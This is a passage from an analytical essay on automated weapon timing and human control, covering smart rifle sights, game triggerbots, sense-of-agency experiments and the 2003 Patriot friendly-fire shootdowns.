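The release condition is mainly geometric. The computer tests whether a bullet fired now would hit the target the shooter has locked onto. Ehrlich's patent also describes a version that demands greater precision when other people are moving near the target, one that recognizes faces marked in advance as friend or foe, and one that blocks fire at friendly troops or into restricted areas.

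However, a patent may describe features that a company never builds, and the sight that soldiers carried in Gaza lacked at least one of these. In December 2023, a major in the Israeli defense ministry's research directorate told the IDF's reporter that recognition of Israel's own troops had yet to be developed. Greater precision would also do little to protect someone who walks into the line of fire behind the target, since a bullet can pass through one person and hit another.

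The same patent also allows for less precision. The tolerance area can be 50% larger than the target. In one mode, meant for suppressing an enemy, the rifle fires at short intervals while the shooter holds the trigger down, even if the computer has found no target. The requirement that a shot should hit is therefore adjustable, and whoever adjusts it also shapes what the shooter permits by squeezing the trigger.

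Engineers can build some moral limits into such a condition. *Systems and methods for restricting a firearm to less lethal shooting* (2026), another Smart Shooter patent, has the computer draw a line across the target's body at a set fraction of the target's height and block any shot that would land above the line. The Belgian manufacturer FN Herstal has built a rubber-projectile launcher that will not fire at a person's head, according to The Debrief's *This Breakthrough AI Smart Gun is Designed to Save Lives*. Both rules work because a computer can find a head or a leg in a picture, but it is much harder to tell from an outline whether a person is still dangerous.

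### The hostage example

Smart Shooter (2025) advertises the sight for shooting at a gunman hiding behind a hostage. The shooter selects the gunman, commits and pulls the trigger, and is assured that the computer will make "the split-second decision on the optimum moment to fire". According to the Jerusalem Post's report on the American contract, operators keep full authority over the decision to engage. The two descriptions are compatible if the moment of firing is only a detail of execution, which it may not be in a hostage rescue.

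The case for the sight is strong if we consider only where the bullet goes. Suppose a strip of the gunman's head 5 centimeters wide is visible at a distance of 50 meters, and the barrel sways as before. The rifle is on target 11% of the time, in passes of about 0.05 seconds. A shooter who tried to fire at the middle of a pass and was 0.05 seconds late would send the bullet almost 5 centimeters to the side, quite possibly into the hostage. A computer can time the shot more accurately. Police marksmen normally rest their rifles on something and sway much less, so the sight helps them less, but the advertisement is right that the timing is tight.

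Now suppose the gunman surrenders, letting go of the hostage and stepping aside with his hands raised. The hostage no longer covers him, so he is easier to hit than at any time before. If the shooter is still squeezing the trigger, the rifle will fire at about the moment the reason for shooting disappears. The order to buy a falling share, described in the first section, had the same weakness.

The shooter is watching and can stop the shot by releasing the trigger, which is a real safeguard. But noticing that a man is surrendering takes longer than noticing that a light has come on, and the rifle may need only a few hundredths of a second with a clear target to fire. A shooter without the sight could also kill a surrendering man, but would be waiting for a good moment with a relaxed finger and would have to pull the trigger to cause the death, whereas a shooter using SMASH is already holding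 the trigger and has to release it to prevent the death.

Ehrlich's patent describes an arrangement that could lengthen the wait. Several snipers at a hostage scene each lock a target, and the system gives the command to fire only when all of them would hit. If three snipers each had the sway in the first example, independently of one another, all three would be on target together about 2% of the time, and waits of a couple of seconds would be normal. The timing of each sniper's shot would then depend on how steadily the others were aiming. The system in the patent also lets someone at a distance lock the target for the person holding the rifle. The Smart Shooter data sheet lists an add-on that passes targets between users, so the person squeezing the trigger may not be the one who picked the target.

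A cautious police force could avoid most of this by having the shooter lock on to the gunman early but squeeze the trigger only when ready to fire at once, and let go if the rifle hadn't fired within a second or so. The computer would then correct small timing errors without acting on an old decision. The maker could enforce the same rule by making the lock expire after a short time, so that the shooter had to squeeze again.

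### AIMLOCK, which steers the barrel

Unlike SMASH, which automates the timing of a shot, the experimental American system AIMLOCK automates the shot's direction. The weapon floats inside a frame that the soldier holds, and motors keep the barrel pointing at the target while the soldier shakes, walks or rides in a vehicle. According to the U.S. Army, the computer searches the view for known types of target, highlights them for the soldier to assess, and continuously corrects the aim. The soldier still pulls the trigger, as the Army also stresses in a briefing published by the defense industry association NDIA.

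AIMLOCK keeps the barrel on target, so the soldier doesn't have to wait for it to line up. The bullet leaves when the soldier pulls the trigger, so the decision to shoot and the shot nearly coincide, and the soldier can hold back until then. If timing is part of the decision, AIMLOCK looks clearly preferable to SMASH. The Army nevertheless writes that AIMLOCK "largely takes the Soldier out of the loop".

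The Army has a point, because the two systems fail differently. Suppose two men cross paths and the tracking software mistakes one for the other. With SMASH, the shooter would have to swing the rifle onto the wrong man to hit him, and would have a good chance of noticing the mistake. AIMLOCK's motors would make that movement, and a soldier already pulling the trigger might not notice in time. Automatic steering therefore puts the choice of target at greater risk than automatic timing does, although automatic timing does more to weaken the decision whether to shoot.

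A manufacturer could combine automatic aiming with automatic timing of the shot. A list of Smart Shooter's patents at IPqwery includes a sight that also works on a motorized stand, where it tracks the target and moves the weapon itself. If such a weapon also timed its own shot, its operator would only choose the target, give permission and withdraw it. Aim assist in video games helps only with steering. It nudges a player's crosshairs toward an opponent, but the player still presses the button.

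## Aim assist and laboratory tests of the feeling of control

Shooting games can help players with their aim or with the timing of their shots, and game makers treat the two kinds of help very differently. Aim assist exists mainly for people who play with a thumbstick, which is less precise than a mouse. Some games slow the player's turning while the crosshair is over an opponent. Others drag the crosshair along as the opponent moves, or bend a shot that would narrowly have missed. Makers of console shooters openly include aim assist, and professional *Halo* and *Call of Duty* players compete with it switched on. Mouse players often complain that it is too strong to be fair.

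A triggerbot is a program that fires the player's gun when the crosshair crosses an opponent. The player still has to aim, so a triggerbot does roughly what the SMASH sight does, except that SMASH fires only at a target the shooter has picked. Makers of competitive shooting games regard triggerbots as cheating and ban players they catch using one.

### Why automated timing counts as cheating

Aim assist also makes timing easier, which blurs the line between it and a triggerbot. Suppose a player's crosshair sweeps across an opponent in 80 milliseconds, and the player tries to fire in the middle of the sweep. If the player's timing errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds, 58% of the shots will hit. An aim assist that halves the turning speed keeps the crosshair on the opponent for 160 milliseconds, which raises the hit rate to 89%. A triggerbot that checks the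 screen every few milliseconds would hit almost every time.

With aim assist, the player still has to judge when to fire, so someone with better timing will hit more often. A triggerbot does the timing for the player, so two players with very different reflexes would fire at the same point in the sweep, and a contest that is partly about timing couldn't be used to compare them.

Valve, which makes the team shooter *Counter-Strike 2*, had to decide whether to allow keyboards that automate part of a player's movement, a much milder aid than a triggerbot. Bullets in the game scatter widely while the shooter is running, so players have to stop to shoot straight. The quickest way to stop is to release one direction key and tap the opposite one, with no gap or overlap. When the player presses the second key, some newer keyboards stop sending the signal for the first, even if it is still held down.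 Razer calls its version Snap Tap. esports.gg's *Valve ban snap tap and other movement automations in CS2* cites an analysis of match recordings that found four players using such a feature at one professional tournament, six at another and two at a third.

In August 2024, Valve (2024) announced that it might remove players from a match if it suspected them of automating several actions from a single input. It said that "coordination and reaction time" had always been key to mastering the game. The patch notes, which Dust2.us' *CS2 8/19 Update* (2024) reproduces, cover automated shooting as well as movement. Valve also disabled, by default, key bindings that combine several actions. One popular binding made the character jump and throw a grenade with a single key press, so the grenade always left the hand at the same point in the jump. According to PC Gamer's *Valve says 'we've decided to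 draw a clear line'*, Valve had previously allowed such shortcuts. Under the new rule, it at first removed players only from matches on its own servers.

The rule proved hard to enforce. Ahmed's *Counter-Strike 2 players report being wrongly kicked for “input automation”* describes complaints from people who said they had used no automation. The game receives only key signals and their arrival times, so it is easy to mistake very good human timing for a machine's.

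These rules are about credit. A player who wins with a triggerbot deserves no credit for the timing of the shots, but is entirely responsible for using it. Armies and police forces want a justified shot to hit and have no reason to care whether a person or a device timed it. So Valve's rule doesn't imply that a soldier who leaves the timing to a sight has lost control of the shot. Psychologists have ways of studying the separate question of whether the soldier would still feel like the one who fired.

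### Ratings and intentional binding

The sense of agency is a person's experience of causing an action and its effects. The simplest way to measure it is to ask people, after each attempt at a task, how strongly they feel that they did it themselves, such as on a scale from 1 to 7. But people may base their answers on what they know about the equipment or on how well the attempt went.

Intentional binding is an indirect measure of the sense of agency that Haggard and two colleagues described in 2002. In the usual experiment, a person presses a key at a moment of their choosing, and a tone follows about a quarter of a second later. The person watches a rotating clock hand and reports where it was at the key press or at the tone. People tend to place the press too late and the tone too early, so the two seem closer together than they were. When Haggard's team made people's fingers twitch with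 a magnetic pulse to the brain, the twitch and the tone seemed further apart than they were, as *Evaluating the Bayesian causal inference model of intentional binding through computational modeling* recounts. Other experimenters skip the clock and have people estimate the interval directly. On the standard interpretation, the shorter the interval seems, the stronger the sense of agency.

Critics reply that the interval can also shrink for reasons unrelated to intention. *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action* describes a 2019 virtual-reality experiment in which people either pressed a virtual button or kept still while a virtual hand pressed it. The interval shrank equally in both cases. The experimenters concluded that people perceive any events they see as cause and effect as closer together in time.

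In *Intentional binding*, Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024) reported three versions of this experiment, each with 26 people. All three results differed from the 2019 result. In the version closest to the original, people estimated the interval at 378 milliseconds on average when they pressed the button themselves and 410 when they watched the hand do it. The averages were 271 and 335 milliseconds in one of the other versions, and 315 and 351 in the other. Wiesing and Zimmermann concluded that intention does matter.

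However, people who press a button themselves also feel their finger move. In *Intentional binding without intentional action* (2019), a post on the NeuroBanter blog, one of the original experimenters admits that the virtual-reality setup could not separate this sensation from the intention. Kong, Aberkane and colleagues (2024) did separate them in *No evidence in favor of the existence of “intentional” binding*. In their first experiment, 43 people pressed a key, had the experimenter push their finger down on it, or heard a tone instead, and then estimated the time between that event and a later tone. A cross disappeared from the screen shortly before the first event to make it similarly predictable in all three conditions. The interval seemed no shorter after a voluntary press than after a forced one, but both seemed shorter than the interval between two tones.

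If Kong and colleagues are right, the sensation of a moving finger could also explain what Wiesing and Zimmermann found. That dispute isn't settled, but two other studies also give reason to be careful about using binding to measure control over machines. *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* (2026) reports that binding reflected the sense of agency when two people acted together, but not when a person acted with a computer. In *Intentional binding decreases during learning* (2025), Seghezzi, Parés-Pujolràs and Haggard report four experiments in which people learned when to act. Under some conditions binding weakened as they learned, although one might expect people to feel more in control as their timing improves.

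### An autopilot that takes over step by step

In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) used both measures in a simulated flying task. Thirteen people from a French aerospace laboratory, none of them expert at controlling aircraft, watched an aircraft follow its route. When another aircraft got in the way, the participant or the computer had to choose a new heading, set it with a scroll wheel and press a button to carry it out. The researchers automated one more of these steps at each level.

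| Level | Chooses the heading | Sets the heading | Presses the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Person | Person | Person |
| 2 | Computer | Person | Person |
| 3 | Computer | Computer | Person |
| 4 | Computer | Computer | Computer |

A message appeared 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds after the command took effect, showing whether the maneuver had worked, and participants estimated the delay. After every nine trials they also rated, from 0 to 3, how strongly they felt they had caused the maneuver. The ratings fell and the delay estimates grew longer with each increase in automation, though the estimates changed clearly only at the two longer delays.

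Within each person, the two measures correlated strongly (−0.84 on average), which Berberian and colleagues take as support for binding as a measure of agency. But each correlation rests on only four points, one per level, and any two quantities that change steadily over four levels will correlate strongly. Participants also had less to do at each successive level. Time tends to seem shorter to busy people, so the estimates might have lengthened even if the sense of agency had no effect on them.

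At level 3, people still pressed the button that executed the maneuver, but they felt less responsible for it than when they had also chosen or set the heading. Controlling the timing was not enough to preserve their feeling of control. The experiment did not include the reverse arrangement, in which a person chooses the heading and the computer picks the moment to execute it. That arrangement would more closely match a naval gun or a computerized rifle sight.

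### A machine that moves the finger early

Experiments with electrical muscle stimulation come closer to this reverse arrangement. In *Preemptive Action*, Kasahara, Nishida and Lopes (2019) asked 12 people to tap a target on a touchscreen as soon as it appeared. Electrodes on the forearm made the ring finger tap involuntarily at a random moment, from 200 milliseconds before the target appeared to 400 milliseconds after. People then rated the tap from 1 ("I did not do it") to 7 ("I did it").

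When the machine moved the finger at about the moment the target appeared, the average rating was 1.25. When it waited 300 milliseconds, by which time people were reacting anyway, the average was 6.81. Kasahara and colleagues fitted a curve to the ratings in between. If *g* is the number of milliseconds by which the machine beats a person's usual reaction time, and felt agency runs from 0 to 1, the curve is

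felt agency = 1 / (1 + exp(0.017(*g* − 77.6))).

This gives 0.79 when the machine gains no time, 0.5 at a gain of 78 milliseconds and 0.2 at 160. The researchers recommended a gain of about 80 milliseconds as an equal compromise between speed and agency. At that gain people have lost half of the feeling that they acted, so the claim of faster reactions "Without Compromising Agency" in the paper's subtitle is overstated.

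In a second study, 12 new participants tried the recommended timing. Their ratings were higher than when the machine fired as soon as the target appeared, but lower than for taps they made themselves while feeling a harmless tingle. When they relaxed and let the machine do everything, the average rating was 1.1. The finger moved about equally fast whether or not they were trying to tap, so the machine evidently produced the movement in both cases. Participants felt partly responsible for the movement if they had been about to tap anyway, but hardly responsible otherwise.

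Every trial in these studies called for a tap, so the machine could never trigger a tap when the person should have kept still. In *Myo Action*, Tanaka, Hsu, Lopes and colleagues (2026) instead asked twelve people to tap when a green light came on and keep still when a red one did. One device stimulated the finger at a fixed time, on average 179 milliseconds after the light, whatever its color. Participants could rarely resist it on red lights. They responded correctly in only 50.4% of all trials, about what they would have scored by tapping every time, and rated their control on red trials at 1.5 out of 7.

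The fixed-time device was meant only to speed up a tap, but it did not wait for the person's decision, so it also took over the decision whether to tap. The team's own device waits until it detects the electrical activity in a muscle just before the muscle moves, then stimulates the same muscle so that it contracts faster than it would unaided. With this device, people were right in 89.2% of trials and rated their control at 6.1 on red trials and 5.3 on green ones. However, the gain in speed was smaller. In a simpler task, in which people tapped every time, the device made them only 23 milliseconds faster.

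People also felt less in control when the fixed-time device made the tap they wanted. They rated their control at only 3.5 on green trials, although the taps came just 26 milliseconds sooner than in practice. Kasahara and colleagues' curve would predict a rating above 5. The comparison is rough because the people and the wording of the question differed, but a machine that moves someone against their will half the time may feel alien even when it does what they want. One participant said of the red trials, "I just stopped paying attention."

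The SMASH sight also depends on a signal from the body, the finger's continued squeeze on the trigger. That squeeze reflects an earlier decision, whereas the muscle signal comes a few hundredths of a second before the movement.

### When better results feel like more control

People also judge their control by how well they do. In *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action*, Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2015) had 17 students steer a moving dot into a square with two keys. The dot responded to each key press after 100, 400 or 700 milliseconds. In half of the 60 trials, the computer secretly helped. Once the dot was heading roughly the right way, the computer ignored any command that would have turned it away from the square.

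This assistance discarded 31.5% of the commands at the shortest delay (100 milliseconds), 43.5% at the middle one and 50.4% at the longest. Even so, at the two longer delays students reached the square faster and felt more in control with the assistance than without it. At the shortest delay, it changed neither their speed nor their ratings of control. Only one student noticed that many commands had no effect when the dot was on course. Wen and colleagues suggest that people infer control from success when they can't easily match each command to its effect.

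This feeling of control was an illusion as far as individual turns are concerned, but the help may have increased the students' control over the result. They wanted the dot in the square, not a particular series of turns, and the help made it easier to get it there. Under Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven's tracking condition, a system should respond to people's reasons, and by that standard the assisted dot did better than the dot that only followed commands. The same could be said of aim assist as long as the player wants to hit the opponent nearest the crosshair, but the pull gets in the way if the player is trying to hit someone else.

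Luck also affects the feeling of control. Oishi, Tanaka and Watanabe (2018), in *Feedback of action outcome retrospectively influences sense of agency*, used a similar task in which the target kept changing color unpredictably. Participants succeeded if the target was white when the dot arrived and failed if it was blue. They reported more control after successes than after failures, although they had steered almost identically in both cases. A shooter interviewed after a computer-timed shot may likewise remember having more control if the shot hit the right person than if it hit a bystander.

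### Giving an instruction and letting a computer act

Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, tested what people feel when a computer carries out their instruction. The second of their two online studies had 50 participants. A key press made a computer voice say "left" or "right", and a game character then moved in that direction to win or lose points. In some rounds people chose the direction with an arrow key, and in others they pressed the space bar and the computer chose at random.

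Participants underestimated the interval between their key press and the voice, which the researchers interpret as binding, but not the interval between the voice and the character's movement. This was true no matter who had chosen the direction. But when the researchers asked directly, participants mostly said they had caused the movement if they had picked the direction, and mostly denied it if they hadn't. Didion and colleagues conclude that people have no immediate feeling of having produced the final outcome but can judge on reflection that they caused it. They recommend designs that encourage such reflection.

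The evidence about the immediate feeling is weaker than the evidence about the judgment. The researchers measured the interval between the computer's voice and the movement, not between the person's key press and the movement. They also analyzed the errors that remained after a statistical correction for the length of the interval. These remaining errors average about zero over the whole data set, so they can show that binding was weaker in the second interval than in the first, but not that it was absent.

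The ratings are more useful for thinking about delegation. People who tell a computer exactly what to do are more likely to feel responsible for the result than people who only start it. A specific authorization might therefore keep people feeling responsible even when a machine chooses the moment to act. But the machine in these studies acted within about a second, and none of the experiments tested whether people still feel responsible when they gave the instruction hours earlier.

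### What the feeling implies about responsibility

A person can feel in control without being in control. Toida (2026), in *Forced Yet Free*, discusses forcing, a stage technique in which a magician steers a spectator to a particular card while the spectator feels entirely free to choose. Wen and colleagues' students felt more in control while the computer was discarding their commands. People can also feel less in control than they are. According to *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, people who order someone else to do something feel less agency than when they do it themselves. Yet they may have decided exactly what would happen.

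Someone who feels in control without being in control may accept blame that belongs to others. Kasahara and colleagues showed that designers can strengthen the feeling of "I did it" by adjusting when a machine moves someone's finger, without giving that person any more power to stop it. A manufacturer could use the same method to make operators willing to take responsibility for things they could not have prevented. Crootof's scapegoat, the operator who presses a button whenever a light comes on, might even agree that they were to blame. An investigator should therefore give little weight to an operator's feeling of having been in control and look at what the operator knew and could have changed.

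A commander who approved an attack, understood the weapon and had time to call it off is accountable for the attack, even if they did not feel in control. But losing the feeling of control can make people less ready to step in beforehand. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* notes that researchers have proposed this loss as one reason why operators struggle to take back control when automation fails. *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking* (2025) reports two experiments in which automation changed people's sense of agency, which in turn affected the risks they took. Designers therefore have a reason to care whether operators feel in control, though Berberian and colleagues left open whether operators who feel more in control also perform better.

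Actual control can be tested by giving people a reason not to act and checking whether the action still happens, as Tanaka and colleagues did with a red light. People had almost no control over whether they tapped when the device used fixed timing, but kept most of their control when it waited for muscle activity. Researchers could test the SMASH sight in the same way by having soldiers hold the trigger on simulated gunmen, some of whom would drop their weapons at unpredictable moments. They would then compare how many shots still went off with the sight and with an ordinary rifle.

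## The Patriot battery that shot down a US Navy jet in April 2003

In the cases so far, someone decided to fire and a machine then chose the moment. On April 2, 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down an American fighter after an officer gave an order that seems to have meant only "get ready". The Patriot is a mobile system that fires guided missiles at aircraft and other missiles.

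### How a Patriot battery comes to fire

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station on a truck, where two soldiers watch radar screens. It reports to a battalion headquarters that coordinates several batteries. The computer classifies each object the radar follows, called a track, mainly by how it flies, and shows a symbol for an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery also sends out a coded radio signal that friendly aircraft should answer automatically. If no answer comes, the computer is more likely to treat the track as hostile.

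Hawley, a US Army psychologist who began working on the Patriot in the late 1970s, describes two firing modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorizes the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so an operator who does nothing permits a launch. In this mode the Patriot fits the Red Cross definition of an autonomous weapon, though people supervise it.

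The launchers have their own standby setting, which prevents them from firing in any mode. In automatic mode, a missile launches when the computer has classified a track as a threat and a launcher is ready. Obry's naval gun also fired only when two conditions were met at once, but its gunner knew that closing his switch meant firing.

### The launch on April 2

For weeks, Patriot crews had been seeing missiles that did not exist. Riggs (2004), who was a television reporter with a Patriot battalion in Kuwait before the invasion, describes the problem in *Blue On Blue*. Once, an employee of Raytheon, the manufacturer, burst into the operations center shouting "Don't shoot!", and soldiers said they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. A battery in Jordan had also seen false tracks, but according to an internal Army report that Riggs quotes, nobody told the units in Kuwait that were supporting the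 Marines.

On March 23 another Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado. In response, commanders had batteries put their launchers on standby but leave the computers in automatic mode. Hawley writes that the commanders apparently wanted a "second look" before the system attacked anything.

Shortly after midnight on April 2, two Navy F/A-18s were near Karbala, returning to the carrier *Kitty Hawk*. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarizes the findings of US Central Command, which ran the war. One Patriot battery reported an Iraqi missile to the battalion's command center, which also labeled the track a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also reported a missile and concluded that it was heading for the battery and the troops beside it. Each report made the others seem more believable. Riggs's Army sources said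 the symbol resembled none of the earlier false tracks and the screen showed a launch point in Iraq and an impact point at the battery.

The tactical director, the officer handling the engagement at the command center, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." The second battery was in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and its computer had already classified the track as a ballistic missile. The battery fired two missiles. The crew could have pressed a tab to see whether the object was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the battery fired before anyone checked.

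The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, radioed that he had seen the two launches and tried to evade the missiles. They destroyed his plane in less than ten seconds, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. The battery's screens had shown the jet as an Iraqi missile, and the soldiers celebrated when it disappeared.

Accounts differ on what the radars had detected. Central Command concluded that the batteries mistook the jet for a missile. Hawley writes that radar interference produced a false track. On his account, the Patriot missile switched on its seeker near the end of its flight, searched for a ballistic missile and found White's F/A-18 instead. Riggs reports that none of the battalion's data recorders were working, so it may be impossible to tell which account is right.

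### Whether the order was enough to fire

Hawley says that bringing the launchers to ready was "tantamount to an order to engage", and Scharre (2016) gives the same explanation in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*. The two accounts aren't independent, because Scharre drew on correspondence with Hawley and later wrote the preface to Hawley's paper. But Riggs reported much the same thing 12 years before Scharre. His sources said the order to ready the launchers "cocked the gun" and began a sequence that led to an automated launch.

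The Washington Post reported that the command center ordered two missiles launched, which sounds like an ordinary order to fire. In the official summary quoted by NBC News, the center ordered the battery "to launch status" and two missiles "were launched". According to the summary, soldiers also violated the procedures for obtaining launch status. This wording fits Hawley's account better than the Post's paraphrase does.

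The system therefore very likely fired without any further human command. We know less about what the tactical director intended. Hawley says the director wanted only to prepare, and either didn't know the battery was in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. That is plausible, but the published record contains no statement from the director.

### The Tornado and the false deadline

The Tornado shootdown involved a clearer human decision. Scharre writes that the battery was in semi-automatic mode and that its operator approved the launch. The British inquiry, summarized in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), uses "autonomous" to mean that the battery was working largely cut off from its battalion. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and it relied on a radio relay through a neighboring battery.

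The Tornado had just begun its descent toward an air base in Kuwait when the Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, and the inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. The aircraft did not answer the identification signal, most likely because of a power failure that gave the crew no warning. The battery could not use a second, simpler identification code because nobody had loaded it.

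The soldiers had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, as their rules allowed, and killed both men aboard the aircraft. The inquiry found that if the soldiers had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

The misidentification also created the time pressure. A crew can usually wait for more information about an unknown aircraft, but has to act within seconds if it believes a missile is about to hit. This also happened on April 2, when the supposed missile was predicted to hit the battery. When an operator has to check the computer's classification before a deadline, the deadline also comes from the computer.

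The Tornado case also shows that requiring a person to approve each launch doesn't guarantee much control. The operator decided to fire, but based that decision on a symbol that nobody in the control station could easily check. Roff and Moyes's objection to pressing a button on cue applies more to this operator than to most of the gunners and pilots in the earlier sections.

### Why the crews trusted the computer

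The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defense secretary, identified three shortfalls behind the shootdowns. First, the identification signal had "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises. Second, air defense units did not share enough information about what was in the sky. Third, the Patriot's way of operating was better suited to heavy missile attacks than to this war. It was "largely automatic", and its operators had learned to trust the software.

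The Board's figures help explain why that trust was misplaced. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions in 30 days, while Iraq fired only nine ballistic missiles at areas the Patriots were defending. The table shows the probability that a missile alarm is real, assuming the system detects every real missile and mistakes a small share of friendly flights for missiles.

| Flights that cause a false alarm | False alarms in 41,000 flights | Share of alarms that are real |
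|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 96% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 69% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 18% |

Even if the system handled 999 of every 1,000 friendly flights correctly, more than four in five of its missile alarms in this war would have been false. In a heavy attack with few friendly aircraft nearby, the same system's alarms would nearly always be right. The table leaves out tracks that came from interference alone. Riggs writes that there were hundreds of false tracks, and even 200 of them would have far outnumbered the nine real missiles.

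Agreement between batteries can be misleading for a similar reason. If two radars each show a false missile for one flight in a thousand, for unrelated reasons, both will be wrong about the same flight only once in a million. But if the same interference affects both radars, they may be wrong together almost as often as either one is wrong. The soldiers on April 2 treated the second report as confirmation but had no quick way to tell whether it was independent of the first.

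Training made this worse. The British inquiry found that the Army taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and gave them little practice in spotting false alarms. Hawley (2008), in *Avoiding Friendly Fire Incidents Through Performance Assessment*, reports that two of the Patriot's 11 engagements in the war (18%) hit friendly aircraft, which led the general in charge of the air defense center to ask for a study of how the crews performed. The shootdowns did not surprise Hawley, who had written a paper in 1992 warning the Army about relying on automatic mode. A member of the Army's investigating team later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

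Hawley found that the Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War had made the Army overconfident, and that it then shortened training and used less experienced crews. Soldiers practiced set drills more than judgment. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. The rules required "positive human control", but nobody had clearly defined it, and in practice it could mean little more than having "a warm body" at the console.

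*Machine Failing* (2024) uses the Patriot shootdowns as one of four cases to support a theory that military accidents often originate in how armed forces buy and develop software. This fits Hawley's complaint that the Army usually tested its systems with real users too late to change the design.

### What the Army changed

The Army added more checks before a launch, began training crews on incidents like those of 2003, and taught them to question the computer's classifications. Hawley thinks the most important change was the admission that the system can be wrong. But when he wrote in 2017, training was not much longer than before, soldiers still moved on before they had mastered the job, and similar mistakes still occurred in tests whenever events didn't follow the script.

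The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control over the system's major actions, repairing the identification signal and setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft. Better procedures haven't ended such accidents in the wider US military. In December 2024 the warship USS *Gettysburg* fired at two American jets over the Red Sea and destroyed one. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that an investigation blamed miscommunication and oversights, and found that the ship's captain had a poor grasp of the situation.

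### Whether choosing a mode is an authorization

Someone had put the battery in automatic mode before April 2, and one could argue that this person authorized the launch in advance. People often authorize actions without knowing each case, as when a commander orders sentries to fire at anyone who crosses a fence. Wood's "policy loop" treats the rules people give a weapon much like such an order.

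Still, a mode setting gives a machine much more freedom than the permissions in the earlier cases. A SMASH lock covers one person or drone, while automatic mode covers anything the computer classifies as a ballistic missile for as long as the mode is on. At the rate the Defense Science Board gives, coalition aircraft flew about 57 missions an hour across the region. Leaving the mode on for an hour therefore meant trusting the computer to tell all of those flights in the battery's area from missiles. A person who knew the false alarm rate might reasonably do that during an attack, but it is hard to defend when nearby batteries keep detecting missiles that aren't there.

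The commanders' actions on April 2 give a further reason to doubt that the setting counted as permission. They had put the launchers on standby because they no longer wanted the computer to fire on its own. That suspended any general permission implied by the mode until someone took that second look.

The order to ready the launchers was supposed to come after the second look, but it was a poor way to express a decision to fire. It only prepares the launchers in semi-automatic mode, whereas in automatic mode it causes a launch if a missile track is on the screen. If Hawley is right about the tactical director, one person had chosen a mode and another had readied the launchers, but nobody had decided to fire at that track.

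The tactical director was in a similar position to someone who turns the water back on at the main to fill a bucket, without knowing that a tap upstairs is open. That person caused the flood and may have been careless, but did not decide to flood the bathroom. Likewise, the director's order caused the launch and fixed its timing, because the missiles left as soon as the launchers were ready, but the director did not decide to launch them. This is the reverse of timing delegation, in which a person decides on an action and automation chooses the moment.

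The confusion about modes may have made no difference, because the command center believed that a missile was about to hit American soldiers, and the director would probably have ordered a launch a few seconds later anyway. The operator in the Tornado case approved a launch on similar evidence. But Riggs's sources said that White's companion aircraft also appeared as a missile to a battery about 100 miles further south that night, and that the officers there held their fire despite orders to launch while they examined the flight data. They had more time because they were further from the front. The battery that shot White down might not have had enough time for the same check, and we can't know whether its crew would have made it.

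The director did not decide to launch, and that matters for accountability even if the director would certainly have given the order. Under Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven's tracing condition, responsibility should lead to someone who understood what the system would do. That points first to whoever combined automatic mode with standby launchers without making sure that everyone who could end the standby knew what would follow.

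The Army's board of inquiry focused instead on the operators' ability to destroy a Patriot missile in flight, and recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not doing so. Hawley calls this hindsight, since the evidence that the track was false looked much clearer afterward. Central Command later said no disciplinary action was warranted. The missiles were in the air for only a few seconds, and the director would first have had to realize the launch was a mistake. In automatic mode, an operator's failure to object can count as consent only if the operator knows the system is about to fire and has time to stop it.

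### When there is no time to approve each shot

The best argument for automatic mode is that missiles may arrive too quickly for an operator to decide on each one. A missile flying at three times the speed of sound covers about a kilometer per second, so a battery that detects it 60 kilometers away has at most a minute to respond. The battery's own interceptor needs part of that time to reach the missile. If 12 missiles arrive within the same minute and an operator needs 15 seconds to judge each, the operator can judge only four, and the other eight would get through if each launch required separate approval.

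Hawley accepts this argument for large attacks, but warns that operators who interfere too much can also cause disaster. The Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for defending against nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there are no friendly airliners or fighters to mistake for a target. The Patriot works lower, in much more crowded air. The Army at first instructed operators not to use automatic mode, and its use became common only after the 1991 war.

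The Patriot also did its main job well in 2003. It engaged all nine missiles, and the Defense Science Board counted eight certain successes and one probable one, with no harm to coalition forces. After White's death the Air Force, which controlled the Patriots' operations, forbade them to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defense. Hawley writes that this effectively took the Patriot out of the war, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to ask permission. Iraq fired no more missiles, but if it had, the rule might have led to more deaths than the two shootdowns did.

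When time is short, someone still needs to make the decision, and should make it earlier. A commander who expects a large attack can check which friendly aircraft are nearby, switch to automatic mode, and switch back when the attack is over. That would be a real authorization, although a broad one. In 2003 the missiles came about once every three days on average. Against a single missile, an operator could often approve the track and let the computer calculate and time the interception. Approval would take a few seconds, which a battery near the front may not always have.

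Neither approach works if the people giving orders don't know what their orders will do. Hawley's account suggests an inexpensive safeguard for April 2. Before accepting the readiness order, the control station could have warned that the launchers would fire immediately and prompted for a separate order to engage.

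## Drones that complete an attack after the operator has locked the target

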